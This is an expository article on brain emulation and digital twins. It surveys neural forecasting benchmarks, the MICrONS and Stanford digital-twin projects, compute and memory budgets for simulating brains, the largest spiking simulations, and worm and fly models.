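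Even a crude forecast can have a low error when activity changes slowly, so the results need baselines for comparison. One of the two baselines predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts activity from the neurons' responses to earlier presentations of the same stimulus, since many of the stimuli repeat.

Lueckmann and colleagues tested several kinds of trained model. Some forecast each neuron's activity from its own past, while one, called TSMixer, could combine information from different neurons. Another forecast the three-dimensional video of the brain without first extracting individual neurons.

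The trained models generally beat the baselines. The video model did best overall, which is a little surprising because the extracted activity comes from the same recording. But extraction discards some information, including fine details of the image, and the video model can easily use the activity of neighbouring cells. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models working from extracted activity made too little use of the relationships between neurons' activity. Errors varied across the brain, and the researchers saw a good deal of room for improvement.

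Because the benchmark scores models by their average error, a model can score well and still miss every burst of activity. For example, if a neuron's activity is 0 for 95% of the time and 1 for the other 5%, a model that always predicts 0 has an average error of only 0.05. The benchmark also uses a single fish, so a good score doesn't show that a model would work on another fish.

ZAPBench accepts any type of model, including detailed biological ones, so researchers will eventually be able to compare models with and without this fish's wiring on the same test. If including the wiring improves the forecasts a lot, that will be evidence for the more expensive approach of mapping it. If it doesn't, the map may be missing something important, or half-minute forecasts of calcium may be too easy a test to show the map's value. Zanichelli and colleagues want models to be evaluated on behaviour in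 a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as on predicting activity.

### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

The best-known functional digital twin covers part of a mouse's brain. Eric Wang and colleagues in the MICrONS consortium published it in *Nature* in April 2025. They called it a foundation model, a term for a large machine-learning model that learns from a broad dataset and then adapts to new cases with little extra training. They trained it on calcium imaging of about 135,000 neurons across mouse visual cortex, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

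The mice watched clips from films while researchers recorded their neurons, and the model learned to predict each neuron's response from what the mouse was seeing. Stanford Medicine (2025), whose researchers took part, compares the result to a flight simulator in which scientists can practise experiments. Wang's team tested it in three main ways:

- It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos, and to types of image that were absent from its training.
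- It adapted to mice that had contributed nothing to the original training, using a relatively small amount of data from each.
- It predicted the cell types and locations of thousands of neurons in the MICrONS mouse, along with connections between them, and the researchers checked these predictions against electron-microscope images.

The anatomical test is the most impressive, because the model had learned only from activity. The Debrief, a news site, reports that the team applied it to more than 70,000 neurons. But a model can predict that two neurons are connected without reproducing the connection. Neurons in visual cortex that respond to similar things are more likely to be connected, so a model that describes responses well can also predict wiring fairly well.

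The model covers only the visual cortex, and its training data come only from mice looking at screens. The recordings contain little or no information about how the same neurons would behave after an injury, under a drug or after months of learning, so there is no good reason to trust the model's predictions in those conditions. It also cannot simulate the rest of the brain, because it takes the video as input and does not model how most other regions would react.

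The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* explains why this problem is common. A brain has too many changing variables for an experimenter to control, and a model may depend on something that happened to stay constant during training. For example, if every recorded mouse was awake and calm, the model can't learn how fear changes the brain's responses. The essay still favours more data and more AI, in the hope that models trained on a much wider range of conditions will generalise better. The Enigma Project at Stanford is taking this approach. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models with about a billion adjustable parameters, trained on neural activity, visual input and behaviour together.

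More data would probably improve the forecasts but wouldn't settle how the brain produces the activity. Thomas Serre of Brown University says in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026) that a model can predict neural responses very accurately without using the same mechanisms as the brain. His student Michael Lepori considers it an open question whether such models are more than statistical pattern matchers.

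Digital twins can still be useful. A researcher could test a million images on the twin in a few hours, pick the ten that should excite a certain neuron most, and show only those to a real mouse. A wrong prediction would waste one experiment. The risk is much greater if the researcher treats the twin's predictions as facts about the brain without testing them in the animal.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

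On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to build a model of this general kind for the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are supporting the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to say how much it will receive.

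The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers promise to share the data and models freely with other scientists.

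Participants will do the tasks in two kinds of scanner. One is a 7-tesla fMRI machine, which has a much stronger magnet than an ordinary hospital scanner and can locate activity to about a millimetre. The other is a wearable OPM-MEG helmet, which measures the tiny magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in neurons. The helmet can follow changes from one millisecond to the next but is poor at showing where in the brain they come from (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

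The team hopes that a model trained to match both signals will be more detailed than either, and proposes that it could reach a resolution "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". The idea has some logic. If fMRI shows that two regions responded to a word and the helmet shows signals after 100 and 200 milliseconds, fitting a model to both can show which region probably responded first.

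Inferring the activity of individual neurons would be much harder, because a huge number of different firing patterns could produce the same pair of signals. The model would have to guess the missing detail. Wrong guesses are a known problem in reconstructing what people were looking at from their fMRI scans, which is what a system called Brain-IT does. According to JNS, AI that lacks clear enough clues can produce a realistic picture with an object in the wrong place. Participants will also use the two scanners one after the other, so the two recordings will never show the same moment of brain activity.

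Stanford plans to test the model on conditions left out of its training and on datasets from other groups, and to compare it with simpler models. The most informative outside data would come from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. If the model could predict those recordings in detail, the claim about resolution would be much more believable.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. Collecting 14,000 hours in five years would take about 54 hours of scanning every week. According to Chan, the team was still waiting for ethics board approval to recruit participants as of 11 November.

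The medical goals are harder still. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, wants to know where to perturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. The planned recordings would show how brains respond to sights, sounds and tasks, but they would give only indirect evidence of what happens when a doctor stimulates a particular group of neurons. The model's predictions about where to stimulate would therefore need testing in separate experiments.

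Meta funds a different Digital Brain Project from Stanford's. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026) coordinates it and has selected nine academic groups to collect data, with $500,000 for each. Meta also released TRIBE v2 in March 2026, a model that, according to The Transmitter, was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* describes the model as taking in a stimulus and predicting a blood-oxygen signal.

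### Why a model of blood flow isn't an emulation

An emulation's internal states have to correspond to those of the brain, and blood oxygen levels don't contain enough information to identify those states. For example, a voxel might contain 16,000 neurons, half of which fire ten times a second while the others stay silent. If the two halves swap roles, the total activity is the same and the scanner may detect almost no change. Yet the two patterns could affect the rest of the brain differently and lead to opposite actions. A model could predict the oxygen level perfectly in both cases without representing the difference between them.

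If emulation is defined relative to a level of detail, a model could emulate a brain at the level of whole regions, but its parts would have to correspond to those regions and affect one another as the regions do. A network trained only to turn videos into fMRI signals may produce the right outputs without this structure. It would also fall well short of a minimal brain emulation, because it contains no copy of the brain's individual neurons or synapses.

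Other fMRI-based models include some biology. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes personalised models of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 connected brain regions containing simplified groups of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Researchers adjusted the models until the simulated scans resembled each person's real ones. The personalised models fitted the scans 12% better on average than group models.

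The researchers also compared the models' excitability settings with the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most neurons' cell bodies. They hadn't used grey matter volume to fit the models. The average correlation was 0.266, so the two measures share about 7% of their variation (0.266 squared). This suggests that the settings reflect something real about the brain, but most of the variation has other causes.

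The word "twin" also implies a copy of a particular person. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that University of Warwick researchers would reserve the term for models that represent one living person and change as new measurements arrive. They propose grading brain models by how much biological measurement constrains them rather than by neuron count. A simulation of 86 billion neurons with mostly guessed connections could then rank below a much smaller model based on good data.

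## How much computing power does a brain model need, and what have the largest simulations shown?

Two Chinese teams have run models with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. No human connectome exists, so their software generated the individual connections. The computing power needed to run a network this large depends mainly on how detailed each model neuron is and how many synapses connect the neurons.

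### One neuron, one millisecond at a time

Most very large simulations use point neurons. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which has one equation:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I(t)

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. V_rest is the voltage at which the neuron settles without input. I(t) is the current flowing in at time t, mostly through synapses, and R is the membrane's electrical resistance, so R × I is how far a steady current would eventually raise the voltage. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest more strongly the further it has risen. The time constant, τ, determines how quickly the voltage responds.

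The equation never produces a spike by itself, so modellers add a rule. When V reaches a threshold, the computer records a spike, sends it to the connected neurons and resets V.

A computer solves the equation in small steps of length Δt:

new V = V + (Δt/τ) × [R × I − (V − V_rest)]

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −55 and resets to −70. Its time constant is 10 milliseconds, and a steady current of 0.3 nanoamps flows through a resistance of 100 megaohms, so the input (R × I) is 30 millivolts. In each one-millisecond step, the voltage changes by a tenth of the sum of the input and the leak.

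| Time (ms) | V (mV) | Input (mV) | Leak (mV) | Change in the next step (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.0 | +30 | 0 | +3.0 |
| 1 | −67.0 | +30 | −3.0 | +2.7 |
| 2 | −64.3 | +30 | −5.7 | +2.4 |
| 3 | −61.9 | +30 | −8.1 | +2.2 |
| 4 | −59.7 | +30 | −10.3 | +2.0 |
| 5 | −57.7 | +30 | −12.3 | +1.8 |
| 6 | −55.9 | +30 | −14.1 | +1.6 |
| 7 | −54.3 | | | Spike, then reset to −70 |

If the current continued, the neuron would fire every 7 milliseconds, or about 140 times a second, which is very fast for a neuron in the cortex. With a current of 0.12 nanoamps, the voltage would rise slowly towards −58 millivolts and the neuron would never fire. In a network, the input arrives as thousands of small pulses from other neurons, so whether a neuron fires depends on how many arrive close together.

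Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain activity, plus more for the synapses.

### What more detailed neurons cost

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. It needs no threshold rule, because the spike comes from the channels in the membrane:

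C × dV/dt = I − g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na) − g_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) − g_L × (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is how easily current flows when all the channels of that type are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and track how far the channels' gates have opened. When the voltage rises, sodium gates open and let in sodium, which raises the voltage further. A moment later the sodium channels shut and potassium flows out, which brings the voltage down again.

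The computer now has to update four quantities instead of one, and the gates follow complicated equations. This takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, but the model reproduces the shape of a real spike and how a neuron's readiness to fire depends on its recent activity. The Izhikevich model, a popular compromise, has two variables and four adjustable parameters. It can imitate bursts and other firing patterns without representing the channels. It can use as few as 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, though accurate solutions can require many more.

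A multi-compartment model divides a neuron into pieces, applies equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's to each one, and adds the current that flows between neighbouring pieces. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. Two to five pieces may be enough for many purposes, but some models use hundreds or thousands.

Simulating every atom in a whole brain would be infeasible. Even on powerful hardware, atomic simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open.

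### A budget for a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron and its synapses takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the high ones are for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with five compartments and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the computing power and memory needed to simulate a brain in real time. A petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second, and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

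| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Arithmetic | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP/s | 26–344 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1.05–2.1 terabytes | 1.3–2.6 petabytes |
| 288 GB processors needed for the memory | 4–8 | 4,500–9,000 |

For the mouse, the report rounds these figures to about 0.1 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, the processor it uses for comparison, can do arithmetic that fast but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need at least four of them to fit.

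The human column assumes that simulating a human neuron takes the same resources as simulating a mouse neuron, which may be too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a human model with five-compartment neurons would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which initially had 100,000 processors. Schons's guide gives a wider range of 1 to 100 kilobytes per neuron, which would require 300 to 30,000 of the 288-gigabyte processors. The Allen Institute describes the requirement as something like an entire data centre.

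Synapses account for most of the computation and memory. A point neuron's own equation takes at most 40,000 of the 300,000 operations per second at the low end. The 15 kilobytes of memory can hold 3,750 numbers of 32 bits each, but a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only one, for its voltage.

The budget leaves out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, and it covers only running a finished model. Finding the right parameters could require thousands of runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider the computation needed for that too variable to estimate.

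### Why memory and communication run out first

A computer with too little arithmetic speed can still run a model slowly, but one with too little memory can't hold the model at all. Even when everything fits, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, because it does very little work on each number it fetches. For example, it might fetch the strength of a synapse, add it to the receiving neuron's input and then need another number from a different part of memory.

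This problem has grown because processors have improved faster than the parts that supply them with data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The American supercomputer El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

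*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the two human-scale runs, which illustrates the imbalance. The simulation used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A node is a small group of processors that share memory. Together, these nodes have a peak of about 2,200 petaFLOP/s, but the simulation sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or about 1% of that peak.

The team's measurements also show why links between nodes are a problem. When a neuron fires, its spike has to reach every part of the machine that holds one of its target neurons. On average, each part had to send spikes to about 19,000 others. The messages averaged 357 bytes, but the network works efficiently only with messages of several kilobytes. Sending the small messages separately would use only about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

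CerebroSim reduces the waste by bundling messages going the same way. It also uses the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. If a spike isn't due at its target for another 75 time steps, the computer can send it whenever the network is free during that time.

A third technique saves memory by recalculating synapses instead of storing them. A random-number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so software can regenerate a neuron's list of targets each time the neuron fires. But this works only for connections that come from a formula, which a measured connectome doesn't have. The computer would have to store the connectome, along with any changes due to learning, so an emulation could need far more memory than a randomly wired network of the same size.

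### Neuromorphic hardware

Conventional simulations typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, even if nothing has happened there. A synapse that receives only five spikes a second still gets 10,000 updates a second. An event-driven program updates it only when a spike arrives, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the total arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude.

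Neuromorphic chips are built to run spiking networks in this way, usually with memory close to the circuits that use it. IBM's TrueNorth chip had 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses in 2014. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, with about 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses.

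These systems have many more neurons than a mouse brain but fewer connections per neuron. Hala Point has about 111 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 4,000 in the mapped sample of mouse cortex. The event-driven approach also saves less when many neurons fire at once, and it works poorly for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons because their voltages and gates are always changing.

Developers can compare such hardware with ordinary computers by running the same model of a small cortical circuit on both. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes how this shared test has also helped programmers find bottlenecks in software for graphics processors.

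### Estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰

The mouse and human budgets are based on the assumption that fairly simple neuron models are good enough. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a human brain and estimated the arithmetic needed for most of them.

| Level | Name | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Analog network population | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
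| 5 | Electrophysiology | 10²² |
| 6 | Metabolome | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ |

El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly enough arithmetic speed for level 4. Level 5 would take nearly 6,000 such machines. If peak speeds continued to triple every two years, a single machine could match their combined speed in about 16 years, though its memory and links would probably fall further behind its arithmetic speed.

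The two documents also define a detailed neuron differently. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 figure works out to more than 100 billion operations per second per neuron. The 2025 budget has only 4 million, even though it includes ion channels and five compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that their budget isn't an upper bound and that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

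In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, without copying how the brain performs them. One of his methods took the computing that machines need to do the retina's work and scaled it up to the whole brain. Most of his methods gave answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

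Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is 26 to 344 times lower than the human budget in the earlier table. The two estimates are compatible because software that only has to match the brain's abilities can skip any biology that doesn't contribute to them. A computer that meets his estimate may therefore not be powerful enough to run an emulation.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to simulate a rodent brain in biological detail. In 2009 he told a TED audience that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years.

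Blue Brain's best-known result, published in *Cell* in 2015, was a model of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with some 31,000 multi-compartment neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no connectome of the tissue. They recorded and traced neurons from slices of rat brain, packed digital copies of their shapes into a virtual block, and had software place synapses where branches came close together. The software then removed some synapses to match the numbers seen in experiments.

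The model reproduced several experimental findings without further tuning, which was evidence that it captured some of the tissue's general behaviour. For example, its neurons switched from firing together to firing irregularly when the simulated calcium level changed. The model had no body and no task, so these results didn't show that the circuit could do anything for a rat. Blue Brain later built a model with 4.2 million neurons. Schons estimates that rats have roughly three times as many neurons as mice, so that was about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain.

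By then, Markram had persuaded the European Commission to support a much bigger effort, the Human Brain Project. It began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years and was best known for its promise to simulate a human brain. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds more signed later. They argued that the project was badly governed, likely to fail, and too narrow, especially after its leaders cut back research on cognition.

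In 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project replaced its three-person executive board, which included Markram, and put more of its effort into shared tools. It ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform with brain atlases, data and simulation software. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and former members took its models to a new nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute.

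A faster computer wouldn't have made the original plan work, because in 2013 researchers had no complete wiring diagram of even a fly's brain. They still don't have one for any mammal.

### The largest simulations so far

Later teams have built much larger networks, but neuron count can be a misleading measure of size because some of the models with the most neurons have the fewest synapses per neuron.

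| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | MRI scans of one man |
| Human brain, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | MRI and diffusion imaging |
| Random network, Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | Random |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Databases of cell types and connections between regions |
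| Macaque visual cortex, NEST GPU | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 5,900 | Anatomical data and statistical rules |
| Human hemisphere, Jülich | 3.5 million | 42 billion | 12,000 | Diffusion imaging and cortical layers |

Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the first simulation with as many neurons as a whole human brain. An earlier Japanese model had covered the 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum. Feng's team used scans of his own brain to guide the new model's neuron density and connections, and ran it on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of activity took about ten hours, or about 120 times longer than real time. At that speed, a thousand five-minute runs to adjust the model's parameters would take more than a year.

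To check the model, the team converted its spikes into predicted fMRI signals, which correlated moderately with Feng's scans. This suggests that the model captured some of the brain's large-scale activity, but fMRI is too coarse to confirm the behaviour of individual neurons.

Guangnan Feng and his colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion with CerebroSim. Their abstract gives the simulation's arithmetic speed and how efficiently it used extra processors, but not its speed relative to real time or a comparison with brain recordings. They also claim that the system makes "biologically constrained" models practical for studying brain disorders.

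Imaging can only loosely constrain a model with about 100 trillion synapses. If each voxel is a cubic millimetre, a human brain has about 1.2 million voxels, which contain an average of 83 million of the model's synapses each. A scan might show roughly how much tissue connects two regions, but software has to generate the connections between individual neurons.

In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, which they ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) calls it a "virtual copy" of the cortex, with 86 connected regions. The researchers based it on two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections between regions. These describe mice in general, so the model isn't a copy of any one mouse's cortex.

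Each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments, far more than in the human-scale models. The Neulite simulator used a "perisomatic" neuron model, which puts the voltage-controlled channels near the cell body. The branches can carry current, but the model leaves out the effects of channels farther along them.

Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire, a technology news site, that each second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate. He said detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He also thought Fugaku could hold a model of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons.

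The run showed that a computer can handle this much detail at this scale. It simulated the cortex at rest, without plasticity, neuromodulators or detailed sensory input. Arkhipov stressed that running a model does not prove that it is accurate or complete.

**JUPITER.** Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, predicted from runs on other machines that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold a spiking network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Some reports have nonetheless given the impression that JUPITER has already simulated the cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain*, for example, reported that a team had demonstrated that a spiking network could "be scaled up and run on JUPITER" to match those numbers.

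Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons, about a ninetieth as many, and used 1,024 graphics processors on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. For larger sizes, they had four processors each prepare their share of the full network, as if thousands of others were doing the same. They measured how much memory and preparation time the network would need, but did not simulate any neural activity. The 100 trillion connections may also be too few, because elsewhere in the paper the team equates 35 trillion with about 10% of those in the human cortex, which implies a total of 350 trillion.

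The same team ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, about 15 times slower than real time. They compared its firing statistics with those from an earlier version of their software, which was a sensible way to check for programming errors but didn't provide a new comparison with data from a real monkey's brain.

JUPITER has also been used for brain research that doesn't involve simulating spikes. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes its use in training CytoNet, an AI model that analyses microscope images of brain tissue from 21 dead people.

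**Jülich's hemisphere model.** Of the human models in the table, this one has the fewest neurons but the most synapses per neuron. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* reports that the effect of disturbing a single spike spread through the network almost as fast as its connection delays allowed. At this density, even a network with few neurons is slow to simulate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) puts the computing time for ten seconds of activity at about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine. That is about 16 minutes if all the cores work at once, or more than 90 times slower than real time.

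### Why a brain's neuron count doesn't give its abilities

All these models have statistical wiring, in which software picks the individual connections. A network built this way can have the right number of neurons and synapses and realistic average activity without being able to do anything the brain can do.

Suppose each of 100 neurons in one group connects to exactly 10 of the 100 neurons in another. Each neuron in the first group has about 17 trillion possible sets of targets, so the circuit has about 10¹³²⁴ possible wirings, all with the same neuron count, synapse count and connection probability. If an animal uses the circuit to turn away from a threat, only some of these wirings will connect the neurons that detect the threat to the ones that move the right muscles. A wiring chosen at random is very unlikely to reproduce what a particular animal has learned.

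Similarly, a 6502 chip with its 3,510 transistors connected at random would not run *Donkey Kong*, even if the average number of connections per transistor were correct.

Developers sometimes caution against treating a simulation's neuron count as a measure of how much of a human brain it reproduces. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a network of 860 million neurons, 1% of the 86 billion in a human brain, but states that such networks are "not anatomical or functional fractions of a human brain". It also warns that adding machines might not be enough to reach the human number, because the memory needed on each machine grows with the network.

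Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers behind the JUPITER projection, still thinks size matters. He told New Scientist, as quoted by Futurism, that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". This is plausible for patterns of activity such as slow waves, which may need many regions connected over long distances. A small model may also have to replace missing inputs with artificial noise. But a network that produced new patterns of activity would not necessarily be able to plan or speak.

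A better objection is that brains don't start with every synapse specified either. Genes contain far too little information to list 100 trillion connections, so a developing brain must follow general rules and then refine its wiring through experience. A statistical model might therefore acquire abilities if it had the right rules, realistic plasticity, a body and years of experience. It would then resemble Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" emulation. But nobody knows those rules well enough to write them down, and the Fugaku model can't yet change its own connections.

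Statistical wiring is much less of a problem when the question is about averages. A study of how weakening inhibition affects the spread of a seizure may not need a map of any individual's synapses, and researchers can test the model's predictions against recordings from animals. But reproducing a particular behaviour from a specific circuit requires the actual connections, which have been fully mapped only in a few very small animals such as worms and fruit flies.

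## How closely do models of the worm and fruit fly match the animals?

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and an ordinary laptop can simulate its roughly 300 neurons, but no model of the worm is widely accepted as an emulation. The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons, and its first complete brain map was published only in 2024. Yet a very simple model built on that map got most of its tested predictions right. This is partly because researchers have usually wanted worm models to crawl and steer like a worm, while they used the fly model to answer narrower questions, such as whether activating one type of neuron makes a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.

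### OpenWorm

Attempts to simulate the worm go back at least to 1991, when two researchers modelled the physics of its crawling. The Virtual C. elegans project of 2005 simulated how the worm controls its movements, but had to use machine learning to estimate biological values that nobody had measured.

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began in 2011 as a volunteer project that publishes all its code and data. Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues (2015), in *The OpenWorm Project*, gave one of its long-term goals as reproducing the ordinary worm's behaviour in a variety of surroundings. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, describe how the simulation worked three years later:

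1. Someone sets the activity of the neurons by hand.
2. A program called c302 calculates how that activity excites the muscles along the body wall, and how much calcium builds up inside them.
3. A second program, Sibernetic, turns the calcium into muscle contractions. It treats the body as a large collection of particles and calculates how it bends and pushes against the surrounding fluid or gel.
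4. The team compares the movement with videos of real worms.

Signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons received no information when the simulated worm bumped into something. The neurons' activity was also set by hand, so realistic crawling tested the muscles and body, not whether the worm's wiring produces crawling.

The project also lacked basic measurements. Electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the team planned to model the rest on similar channels in other animals. No one knew how detailed the model neurons had to be, either. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) therefore designed the program *c302* to build the same network at several levels of detail, so that researchers could compare the results.

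According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm could demonstrate basic movement by 2025. Sensory feedback was still in development, and following smells, seeking a preferred temperature and learning remained future goals.

### BAAIWorm closes the loop

An animal's movements change what it senses, which changes how it moves next. *Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) included part of this loop in a model of 279 neurons, whose activity changed in response to forces on the simulated body. BAAIWorm (Zhao et al., 2024) goes further by linking the neurons, the body and the surroundings in both directions. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive its muscles, and the movement takes it somewhere with a different concentration.

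BAAIWorm has fewer neurons than the 2019 model but simulates them in much more detail. Its builders divided each of the 136 neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and gave them 14 types of ion channel. They matched five representative neurons to electrical recordings and assigned values to the others according to their function. The simulated body has 96 muscles and runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

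The builders then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging from real worms. They measured the match by comparing how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in the animal. The mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28, so for a pair with a real correlation of 0.5, the model might typically give 0.2 or 0.8. Because the builders had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, the score partly measures how well the tuning worked.

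BAAIWorm moved towards the chemical in a realistic zigzag. Removing its synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches impaired forward movement, which shows that the model depends on these parts but not that their properties match the worm's. A network tuned with all its parts in place will usually get worse when some are removed, even if their properties were wrong. The model also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and has reproduced only this one kind of behaviour.

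### Forecasting a worm's neurons

In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead ignored the biology. They pooled calcium imaging of 284 worms from several experiments and trained artificial neural networks to predict the next moment of activity from the previous ones. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half.

The predictions stayed accurate for about 14 to 21 seconds (20 to 30 time steps of 0.7 seconds each). Like other functional digital twins, the networks contained none of the animal's wiring. They also received no information about its surroundings or behaviour.

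This work gives a rough idea of how much data forecasting needs. For one type of network, doubling the training data divided the prediction error by about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending the forecast from 20 steps to 180, or about two minutes, would take around 30 times as much data, from some 8,400 worms. That increase is 4.9 doublings, which would reduce the error about ninefold, so the estimate apparently assumes that a ninefold smaller error allows a forecast nine times as long. Nobody has tested this assumption, and the trend may not continue that far beyond 284 worms.

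### Is missing data really the obstacle?

Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress in modeling the worm mainly to missing data. When OpenWorm started, researchers had the worm's wiring diagram but very few recordings of many neurons at once. The worm bends constantly, so individual cells are hard to track. Even now, one of the better datasets covers only about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each. No simulation includes neuropeptides, though the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them.

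Consumer hardware can run even detailed worm models, so a shortage of computing power can't be the explanation. Differences between individuals are a more plausible alternative. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The 1986 map combined several animals, so a model that uses it might have a mixture of connections that no living worm has. But worms with different connections all crawl, so many of the differences may not matter much. Modellers could check by running the same model on several of the newer maps, which come from single animals.

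Mistakes in the maps could cause similar trouble. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that reconstruction differences can break trained models of the fly's head compass. If this is also true of the worm, more recordings wouldn't be enough without a more accurate map.

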